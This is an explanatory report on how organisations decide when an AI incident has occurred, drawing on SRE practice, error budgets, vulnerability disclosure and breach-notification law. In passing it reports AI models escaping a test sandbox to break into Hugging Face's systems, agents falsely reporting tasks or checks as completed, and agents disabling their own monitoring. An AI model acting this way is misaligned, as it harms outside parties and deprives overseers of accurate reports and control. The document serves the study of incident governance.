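# Who decides that an AI incident has occurred, and how quickly

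## What it means to declare an AI incident

An AI incident is an event that an organisation or authority has classed as needing an organised response, because an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have done so. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice, or a program might send private files to a stranger. A person, or a rule that a person wrote in advance, then has to class the event as an incident. This step is the declaration, which starts the response and often the countdown to a legal deadline.

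The label a company gives an event determines who hears of it, and until somebody declares an incident, different teams may label the same event differently. Suppose an AI coding tool deletes a customer's records and then reports the job as finished. The engineer who maintains the tool may file a bug and fix it in the next release. If the customer had asked for something forbidden, staff who enforce the usage rules may log a policy violation. The security team may record an alert for unauthorised access, and a researcher may keep the output as a finding for a paper. If somebody declares an incident, the company may call the engineer on duty, a lawyer and an executive the same night.

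Companies sort outsiders' reports in the same way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one reward programme for safety problems and another for security flaws, and its staff may move a report between the two "depending on scope and ownership". Google's reward programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and alignment issues (behaviour that departs from what the makers intended), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages researchers to report both.

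### Agents, evaluations and transcripts

A model is the trained program that turns a prompt into text or other output. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, reads the output, runs any tool the output calls for (such as a command on a computer), adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats until the task ends. So besides producing harmful text, as a chatbot can on its own, an agent can delete files or enter somebody else's computer.

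An evaluation tests a model on set tasks, with a method of scoring. Companies run risky evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to outside systems, to contain the effects of the model's actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls and reasoning. The outcome is distinct from the transcript and refers to the state of the environment at the end of the attempt. For example, an agent that books flights may end its transcript by stating that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

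A pre-release model is one that a company has trained but not yet offered to the public. Only staff and invited testers use it, so the company gets no complaints about it from ordinary customers.

### The six dates

Six dates describe the course of an incident. The right-hand column applies them to an invented retailer whose AI agent answers customers' emails.

| Date | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
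| Onset | The harmful behaviour begins | 2 March: the agent starts attaching other people's invoices to its replies |
| First signal | Evidence first reaches a person or a monitor | 3 March: a customer complains, and a support worker files a bug |
| Declaration | A named person or a rule classes the event as an incident | 23 March: an engineer clearing old bugs recognises a data leak |
| Containment | The harm stops spreading | 23 March, 40 minutes later: the engineer switches the agent off |
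| Notification | Those affected hear of it | 25 March: the retailer writes to the customers |
| Publication | A public account appears | 30 June: the retailer posts a report |

The retailer can truthfully say that it stopped the leak within an hour of declaring an incident and told its customers two days later. But the customer who complained on 3 March waited 22 days for that letter, and the evidence was in a bug list for 20 of them. Disclosure latency, the time to notification or publication, means little unless the reader knows when the count starts. Counted from onset, it was 23 days to notification and 120 to publication.

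Another company might have the opposite problem. It might get its first signal three months after onset because nobody was looking, then declare an incident that same afternoon. That company needs better monitoring, while the retailer, which had its signal within a day, needs someone to check complaints for signs of a leak.

The dates may not fall in this order. An engineer may contain a fault before anyone calls it an incident. Publication can also come first, and a company may learn of its own incident from the press. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed session of 36 experts in December 2025, describes incidents as surfacing mainly through journalism, social media and litigation.

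*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's reporting template includes a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but does not formally define them. The "end" could be the day an engineer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A reader can use the three dates to work out how long detection took, but not how long the company then took to decide that an incident had occurred.

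In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-level harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, for which they cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule triggered whenever such harm is present would be triggered permanently. They propose adopting the approach of banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance.

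### Threshold, severity and authority

Every declaration involves three questions: what threshold an event must pass to count, how severe the event is and so how fast people must act, and who has the authority to decide. An organisation can answer one well and another badly. In the retailer's case, the threshold was hardly in doubt, since a leak of invoices would count almost anywhere, but the support worker either had no authority to declare an incident or did not know who did.

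On the threshold there is no agreement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The most influential attempt comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew the OECD's line at actual harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

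- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have led to an AI incident but did not.

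The AI Incident Database, a public archive with human editors, defines an incident differently from the OECD. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count "near harm" as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database classifies the event as an incident and the OECD classifies it as a hazard. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the editors would usually leave it out. By default, they also exclude errors that stay within testing, which matters a good deal for pre-release models.

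The argument for a low threshold is that near misses are warnings and that small harms can add up to a large one. But a low threshold also means more work for the companies that write the reports and the authorities that have to read them. Experts at The Future Society's session leaned towards a compromise that would define incidents broadly, require reporting of severe ones, and provide voluntary channels for near misses. Reporting laws also differ on where to set the threshold.

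Definitions of severity are hardly more settled. The OECD ranks two categories above an incident. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a disaster may exceed a community's capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

Gomez and colleagues tested a five-level scale on ten real cases and found that neither a mass of non-consensual deepfake images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. The scale's descriptions did not fit distress and loss of dignity. Their framework escalated the two cases only because it let assessors judge many small harms together. Ten cases and one framework are not enough to show how often this happens, but a company that ranks complaints one at a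 time would have the same problem.

### Who could decide, and what each can see

Authority would be a simpler matter if one party held all the evidence. Nobody does.

| Possible decider | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer (on duty for urgent faults) | Alerts, error rates, system logs | That a normal-looking output is wrong |
| Safety team | Flagged conversations, transcripts, test results | What happened after the output left the company |
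| Executive | Summaries from several teams, legal and commercial stakes | Whatever staff did not pass upwards |
| Affected outsider | The harm itself, on their own systems or in their own life | Which model was involved, and why it acted so |
| Regulator | Companies' reports, complaints from the public | Events that no one has reported |
| Public database | News, court filings, company statements | Anything unpublished |

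The largest AI companies monitor their models closely. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough checks on whatever the classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. This monitoring covers only the company's own systems. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer may see its model help someone work towards a weapon and never learn whether anyone was harmed.

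Unlike developers, deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) see its effects in the world but know little about the model itself. Contracts typically prevent the two from sharing what they know, according to The Future Society, so each can plausibly say the harm originated with the other, which gives both a reason not to declare an incident.

### Labels from outside

Public databases have the least inside evidence, but they don't need a company's consent to record an incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses news articles, which language models have sorted since November 2024, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents,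 hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label among its articles. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. The process runs daily on events one to four days old. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and the process does not include asking the company.

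Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a published source, and an editor checks for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To assess the causal role, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The database records allegations without ruling on them, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly". If a company replies, its reply goes into the record as a response, but an incident can be recorded without one.

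In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD and the AI Incident Database both classed this as an incident. In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, software assigned that label on the grounds that the episode disrupted critical infrastructure. That is a generous reading for a host of AI models, although harm to property would have produced the same label. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the incident to 11 July, which its editor had to infer from Hugging Face's account of the intrusion. Outsiders can decide whether a published event counts as an incident in their own lists, but they depend on what the companies release for the dates.

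### Why a misbehaving model is harder to recognise than a crashed server

A rule based on failure rates can declare an incident when a server fails, but it counts a fluent but false answer as a success. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises a high-severity incident when a service's failure rate passes 4% over 60 minutes.

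Between June 2020 and February 2024, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, which suggests that monitors miss many incidents. False alarms were also more common in the generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Some of the difference may be because the services were new, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. The data also end before agents came into wide use.

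Agents also fail in ways that raise no error. In the study of agent bugs already mentioned, Chen and colleagues collected 255 faults from the public issue trackers of four projects. In each case, the harness mishandled a particular response from the model. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result without any warning. Another 71 were crashes. In one silent error, OpenAI's coding agent Codex listed checks it had supposedly run on a web page, but the user had never granted access to the tools and the harness had no record of the calls. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because trackers include only those that somebody noticed.

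*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one continuously running agent system, describes a logging bug that replaced the model's usual data with an error page. The model wrote a confident industry analysis of a platform crisis it had invented, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Incidents are also harder to confirm because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and a fault may depend on a long conversation, the state of the files or the version of the model. An engineer who repeats the request and gets a good answer has learned little about the fault, but may well close the ticket. Even when the fault recurs, people disagree about where it lies. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers attributed the failure to the model.

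A model's intent can also be hard to establish. A model that gets round a restriction may have misread its instructions, followed them too literally or, on some readings, deceived its overseers, and it may be unclear from the transcript which. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of an incident's description. The OECD's automated summary of the Hugging Face episode, however, describes the models as breaking in "to cheat" on a test. The choice of words can have legal weight, because one of the triggers in California's reporting law is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer.

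## How software operators declare incidents

Companies that run large online services have long had to decide when a fault becomes an incident. The best-documented practice is site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google created more than 20 years ago to keep its services running. Google has put its SRE books online, and PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, has published its internal response guide. Both companies adapted the Incident Command System, which Californian firefighters developed around 1970 because crews from different agencies struggled to work together on large wildfires.

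*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a rewrite of Google's main book, so Google's current practice may differ in detail from the free online text.

### From alert to declaration

Monitoring software counts events such as requests and errors, and sends an alert when the numbers look wrong. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022) matches the form of the alert to its urgency. The software pages the engineer on duty if somebody must act immediately, and opens a ticket if the problem can wait a few hours.

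Most alerts never become incidents. Google reserves the term "incident" for problems that are too big for one person and need an immediate, organised response. An incident can also start without an alert, for example when a security team suspects a break-in. Useless alerts make engineers more likely to miss a real failure, for example if they close 95% of the alerts about failed backups without doing anything.

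The engineer who receives the page carries out triage, which means checking what has failed and whether it affects users. The next step is to decide whether to declare an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* gives one team's tests, any of which is enough:

- the team needs a second team to help fix the problem;
- customers can see the outage;
- the problem remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis.

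An engineer can apply all of these without knowing the cause. Under the last one, an engineer who expects to find the answer in ten more minutes still has to declare an incident once the hour is up.

PagerDuty defines a major incident as anything that requires a coordinated response from several teams. Software can trigger the response when a measurement passes a preset limit, and any employee can trigger it with a short chat command. PagerDuty's *What is an Incident?* tells employees who are unsure to trigger the response and set the severity level later. Under that rule, the support worker at the invented retailer could have declared an incident on 3 March, the day the customer complained.

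PagerDuty's *Incident Response Training Course* (2018) reports that incidents ended much sooner once anyone could declare one, though it gives no figures for the improvement. It also reports that interns had triggered the process in their first week and that only two declarations had turned out to be false alarms. *Declare an Incident*, from Datadog, another maker of monitoring software, goes further and treats uncertainty about whether to declare as a reason to do so. The usual justification, set out in Great Circle's *When to Declare an Incident* (2026), is that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a few people's time, while a late declaration can let the damage spread.

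Even companies with rules like these can be slow. Google's *Incident Response* includes timelines for three faults:

| Fault | First signal | Declaration | End of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Kubernetes Engine: customers in Europe could not create new clusters of machines | 6:41 a.m. | 7:06 a.m. | 12:11 p.m. |
| PagerDuty, October 2017: servers' clocks drifted | 7:53 p.m. | 9:49 p.m. | 6:13 a.m. |
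| Google Home, 2017: smart speakers answered commands with errors | 22 May, 11:48 a.m. | Never | 4 June, 3:33 p.m. |

In the Kubernetes case, the engineer took 25 minutes to confirm the fault and declare an incident. Google puts the whole outage at 6 hours and 40 minutes, so it must have begun at about 5:30 a.m. Detection therefore took longer than the decision. At PagerDuty the decision was the slow part. Two teams were working on the clocks by 8:20 p.m., which already met the company's definition of a major incident, but nobody declared one for another 89 minutes, possibly because the fault had little effect on customers.

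The Google Home fault lasted 13 days. A developer noticed on 22 May that speakers were requesting voice-recognition files far too often, paused the software release responsible and filed a bug. The team linked the bug to a known fault, which turned out not to be the main cause. It then raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. Customers began reporting errors on 31 May. By then the fault would have met every criterion for an incident in *Managing Incidents*, although those criteria were one team's and may not have applied to this one. The team raised the limit again, the errors stopped, and the release continued, reaching every device on Saturday 3 June. Half of users' requests failed that weekend. Staff had the evidence throughout but kept it in a bug tracker, much as the retailer did. Google's review concluded that declaring an incident early would have prevented a misunderstanding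 between two groups of developers and led to the cause sooner.

### Severity levels

A severity level tells people how fast to move and whom to call. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* sets out a five-level scale, in slightly more general terms than the one the company uses internally:

| Level | What qualifies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | A critical fault that is affecting many customers; a long, severe loss of function that breaks the service agreement; a newly discovered security flaw that exposes customer data | Major incident: page an incident commander, tell internal stakeholders, notify the public |
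| SEV-2 | The web application is down or very slow for most users; customers cannot properly receive, acknowledge or resolve alerts; PagerDuty cannot properly monitor its own systems; anything else an employee thinks needs an incident response | Major incident: start the full response process |
| SEV-3 | A partial loss of function for a minority of customers; a fault that will probably become SEV-2 if nobody acts; a service with no backup left | Urgent page to the team that owns the service, which makes the fault its top priority, undoes any related recent release, and starts the full response if necessary |
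| SEV-4 | A fault that needs work but does not stop customers using the product, such as delays or one failed machine in a group | Low-urgency page; the team puts the fault ahead of normal work and watches for escalation |
| SEV-5 | A cosmetic problem, or a bug that does not affect use | A ticket for the system's owner |

PagerDuty advises other companies to make their definitions more specific than this, usually by stating a percentage of users or accounts.

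If responders cannot decide between two severity levels, they take the higher one. PagerDuty adopted this rule after its staff spent the first ten minutes of some calls debating whether a fault was SEV-3 or SEV-2, then found it was the more serious SEV-1. The company now bans debate about severity until the postmortem. Datadog also starts with the highest level that might apply, and makes this easier to accept by training its commanders to reassess the level at least once an hour when an incident has a major effect on customers.

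### The incident commander

The incident commander runs the response but does not fix the fault. At Google, the person who declares the incident usually takes the role first and may then hand it over. PagerDuty tried giving the role to whoever joined the call first, but people were afraid of the job and nobody joined for about ten minutes. The company now uses only trained commanders. It also found that no longer requiring deep technical knowledge enlarged the pool of candidates without harming responses.

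The commander gives each task to a named person with a time limit, because a request addressed to nobody in particular tends to go unanswered. During an incident, PagerDuty's commander outranks even the chief executive. If an executive tries to overrule a decision, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?", and most decline. PagerDuty concedes that some companies would find this level of authority hard to accept.

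At Google, an operations lead directs the repair, and only that lead's team may change the system. A communications lead updates everyone else, and the commander keeps a shared document of what the responders know and have tried. PagerDuty sends internal updates only every 20 to 30 minutes, because writing them takes time away from the repair. In the Kubernetes case, declaring the incident paged a customer support engineer, who posted a public notice 18 minutes later. Customers heard about the fault more than two hours before anyone had identified a plausible cause.

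### Postmortems without blame

Teams at Google decide in advance which events require a postmortem, a report written after the repair. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including any loss of data, a visible outage longer than a set limit, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the fault manually. PagerDuty asks for a short postmortem even after a false alarm.

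A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If an employee runs a command that deletes the whole database, PagerDuty's trainers ask why the system let one user do that. The same question applies when an AI agent deletes a database. The rationale for leaving out blame is that people who expect punishment will hide mistakes, so the company learns of faults later or not at all.

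This is plausible, but the evidence that it raises reporting is thin. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages and more reliable systems, but gives no figures for how often staff reported problems before and after. Fewer outages would not show that reporting had increased, because a company whose staff report more freely may well record more incidents. Google also describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer immediately rolled it back, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting in 2014. The engineer was rewarded for a quick repair, and one case cannot show whether other employees reported their own mistakes.

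Sachto and colleagues warn that people hesitate to declare incidents if managers judge teams by the number they declare, so managers should measure the effect on users instead. An AI company that published its count of declared incidents as a safety score would risk discouraging its staff from declaring them. Sachto and colleagues also say that less experienced responders are less likely to declare an incident, which is a reason to train new staff to do it.

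### Error budgets

To decide how much failure justifies waking an engineer, a site reliability engineering (SRE) team starts with a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests that should succeed over a set period. The share allowed to fail is the error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 0.1% of requests to fail. That is equivalent to a complete outage for 43.2 of the period's 43,200 minutes, or 432 minutes in which one request in ten fails.

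The burn rate is the speed at which a service uses up its budget:

burn rate = actual error rate ÷ error rate the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 14.4, the service is failing 1.44% of requests and the budget lasts 50 hours. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at that rate uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer at that point, and suggests two slower alerts alongside it:

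| Share of budget used | Period | Burn rate | Error rate under a 99.9% target | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | Open a ticket |

A complete outage would set off the one-hour alert after about 52 seconds, while a small, steady fault would produce a ticket. A simpler rule, such as alerting whenever errors pass 0.1% over ten minutes, could go off 144 times a day in a service that was still meeting its target. Google also checks that the burn rate has stayed high for the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the fault ends.

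Engineers and product managers agree on the reliability target before an outage occurs. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* credits the method with removing "the politics" from deciding how much risk to accept. Teams can also agree in advance on the consequences of missing the target. Real Python's *error budget* summarises a sample policy from Google under which a team that has used up its four-week budget stops all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. A pager alert gives the evidence to a person with the authority to declare an incident, but does not declare one by itself.

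### Counting failures in a model's behaviour

Google's *AI in SRE* still describes error budgets as the industry standard. To set one for a model's behaviour, a company would have to count bad actions as well as failed requests. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, does this by multiplying the permitted failure rate by the number of decisions:

budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

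Ordinary failures count against the error budget, and so do invented actions, policy breaches, actions outside the agent's permitted scope and cost overruns. An agent that makes a million decisions a month can get 1,000 of them wrong and still meet a 99.9% target. These errors are hard to count because a bad decision often produces no error code. The faults in ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in 2025 included bad answers from services that were otherwise running.

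A company could start with automated classifiers, which can check all traffic as it arrives and feed a burn-rate alert directly. But the flag rate depends on the classifier as well as the model. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag about six conversations in 1,000, and only about 15% of its flags would be correct. A sudden rise in flags would still justify paging someone, provided nobody had just changed the classifier. The company would also have to test the classifier regularly. *When Errors Become Narratives* examined an agent system in which 67 checks had been running empty commands for months without anyone noticing.

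User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to build a classifier for. But they arrive late, and only if someone notices the problem and takes the time to report it. A user may not report an agent that broke into someone else's system if they are happy with the result.

Grading a sample of transcripts gives the closest estimate of the true failure rate. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026), a blog post on AI engineering, recommends grading a random sample of live traffic afterwards to calculate the error rate. It gives 1–10% as the usual share of high-volume traffic to grade. This method works, after some delay, for common faults such as wrong answers, but it often misses rare ones. If graders read 5% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of missing a single serious action.

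Even with better counting, an error budget would miss rare but grave actions. Suppose an agent completes ten million tasks a month with a 99.9% target, which allows 10,000 failures. Breaking into another company's computers once would use 0.01% of that budget. Doing so every day for a month would use 0.3%, and no alert would go off. The agent's operator could count each break-in as 10,000 ordinary failures, but that would have the same effect as a simpler rule that one break-in is an incident.

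Pre-release models have the opposite problem because so few people use them. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, so an engineer would get paged about trivial errors. One of Google's remedies is to generate artificial traffic, and evaluations already do something similar for models. But artificial traffic covers only the situations its designers thought of.

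Google's engineers have found limits to error budgets. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that some losses, including privacy breaches and lost data, now require "error budgets of zero". Similarly, the example targets in *Agent SRE*, a PyPI package for monitoring agents, let an agent fail 0.5% of its tasks but require 100% compliance with policy. Calculating the burn rate for a budget of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the company needs a rule that responds to a single event.

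Software operators already have a few such rules. PagerDuty assigns SEV-1 to a security flaw that exposes customer data, however many customers it affects, and Google's teams commonly require a postmortem for data loss of any kind. An AI company could likewise declare an incident the first time an agent enters an outside system without permission or switches off its own monitoring. The company would have to write its own list of such events, because most of PagerDuty's scale concerns whether customers can use the product, and an agent can do serious harm while the product works normally. For events not on the list, the company would rely on the rule that any employee may declare an incident.

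Falzone and Treynor Sloss also argue that engineers should act before a loss occurs. They call a condition of the whole system a "hazard state" if it will lead to a loss under bad enough circumstances. In 2021, a Google program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received wrong data about a critical service and scheduled a large cut to that service's capacity. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage. A test sandbox with an unintended route to the internet is in a similar condition before any model finds the route. A company that treated the open route as an incident could close it before any harm was done, if its monitoring checked for such routes and alerted someone who could act.

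## How security flaws and data breaches are disclosed

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use to break a system's security, such as an unintended route from a sandbox to the internet. Outsiders often find vulnerabilities before the maker does, and security researchers have developed a procedure that lets the finder decide when the public learns of them. After a data breach, the firm that lost the data usually holds most of the evidence, and its legal deadlines start only when it concludes that a breach has occurred.

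### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to its maker and publishes after a fixed time. A finder who wants help can go through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to makers and organises the response when a flaw affects several of them. A case that goes through CERT/CC runs roughly as follows:

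1. The finder sends a private report. CERT/CC checks it and may turn the case down, for example because the flaw is minor or staff lack time.
2. CERT/CC contacts the maker, which acknowledges the report. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn other firms that use the faulty code, sends the maker a reminder, and publishes anyway.
3. The maker's security staff triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and decide whether to fix it.
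4. The maker develops and tests a fix with CERT/CC's help. If possible, they pass it privately to firms that build on the maker's code.
5. The flaw receives a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Someone also rates its severity.
6. CERT/CC shows the maker and the finder a draft of its notice, typically one or two weeks before publication.
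7. On the agreed date, CERT/CC, the maker and the finder may each publish an account of the flaw and how to fix it.

Many large makers have the right to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. If a maker refuses to number a flaw, CERT/CC can assign the number itself, so the maker's refusal cannot keep the flaw off the CVE list.

The usual severity rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, whose basic formula adds two parts and rounds the sum up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

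impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four values are higher when an attack is easier, for example if it works over the internet or needs no password. Suppose a stranger can read all of a company's files over the internet, without a password or anyone's help, but cannot alter or delete them. Exploitability is then about 3.9 and impact about 3.6, which gives a score of 7.5, or "high". If the stranger can also alter and delete the files, the score rises to 9.8, or "critical".

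The basic score describes only the flaw, so it is the same whether nobody has used the flaw or criminals are using it every day. It therefore cannot replace the severity level that a company gives an incident.

### Who sets the deadline

Each finder chooses a deadline. The best-known one comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. Under its *90+30 policy*, the maker has 90 days from the private report to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details that day.

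| Finder or coordinator | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 days if a fix is on its way, or 3 days under the shorter limit |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner, case by case | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard has to change |
| VulnCheck, a security firm | 120 days | 7 days | None |

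CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies its 45-day deadline whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's staff consider this a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubt that a shorter one would help. The starting point is slightly unclear because the policy counts from the initial report, while CERT/CC's guide for finders counts from the first attempt to contact the maker.

None of these deadlines needs the maker's agreement. CERT/CC tells finders that they own the information and are "free to disclose it on your own at any time", even after they ask for its help. Some reward programmes forbid publication, so finders who join them give up that freedom by contract. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out taking part in such programmes.

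Makers also gain little by dismissing a reported flaw. If a maker replies that a report is invalid or that it will not issue a fix, Project Zero publishes the technical details, reasoning that an ordinary bug needs no secrecy. Google Project Zero (2019) says that makers have assessed its reports much more carefully as a result. In the earlier Google Home case, by contrast, a fault stayed in a bug tracker for days, and no outsider had a deadline for publishing it.

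One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually reveals only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. It adds that a fix tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The first argument depends on attacks being hard to build from a bug report, so it is weaker if an AI agent can do much of that work.

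The team counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) within the 14-day grace period, so the team published only 60 without a fix. It has granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws, which took 216 days.

Project Zero has changed the policy several times. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even if the maker had fixed the flaw much earlier. Willis (2021) announced the extra 30 days for users to install fixes. At the time, the team expected to shorten both periods, starting with 84 and 28 days in 2022, according to Security Affairs' *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*. The current policy still gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 days to install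 the fix.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of publicly announcing each report within about a week. The announcement gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a chip company may finish a fix long before phone makers put it into an update, and that phone makers may not know to ask for it. With the early notice, they know to ask. The public also learns the date of the first signal, which in most incidents only the company knows.

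The trial, still running in November 2026, was also supposed to show how long fixes take to reach users. But Google Project Zero's public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, gives a date for the first protected device in only 11 of the 57 cases closed in 2026. On 3 November, the list included six reports that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and makers had known about the two oldest for 231 days.

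### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After the change, one maker responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own examples, with no comparison group, so makers may have been improving anyway.

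Economists have studied a broader range of makers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if a maker has a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, the average wait is 100 days. Disclosure would raise the daily chance to about 2.5% and shorten the average wait to about 40 days.

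This is good evidence that makers respond to publication, but less direct evidence about deadlines, which are supposed to work before publication. Arora and colleagues also found that makers were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. CERT/CC's deadline may explain this, but makers may instead have taken its reports more seriously. People also do not choose at random which flaws to publish, and the data come from before many companies could update software automatically.

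Other pressures also affect how quickly makers fix flaws. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared flaws shared by different numbers of makers and found that the time to a fix depended on both rivals and firms in other markets that had the same flaw. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that makers released fixes faster under legislative pressure. The evidence therefore supports outside pressure in general, and a finder's deadline is the form that needs no new law.

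### Breach laws and the moment of awareness

A breach, unlike a vulnerability, has already begun to cause damage. The people affected may want to change passwords or watch their bank accounts, but they often cannot tell that anything is wrong. Laws therefore require the firm to report the breach. The time allowed for reporting starts at discovery, the point at which the law treats the firm as knowing about the breach.

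| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | The firm becomes "aware" of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, where feasible | The data protection authority |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | A public company finds that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
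| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

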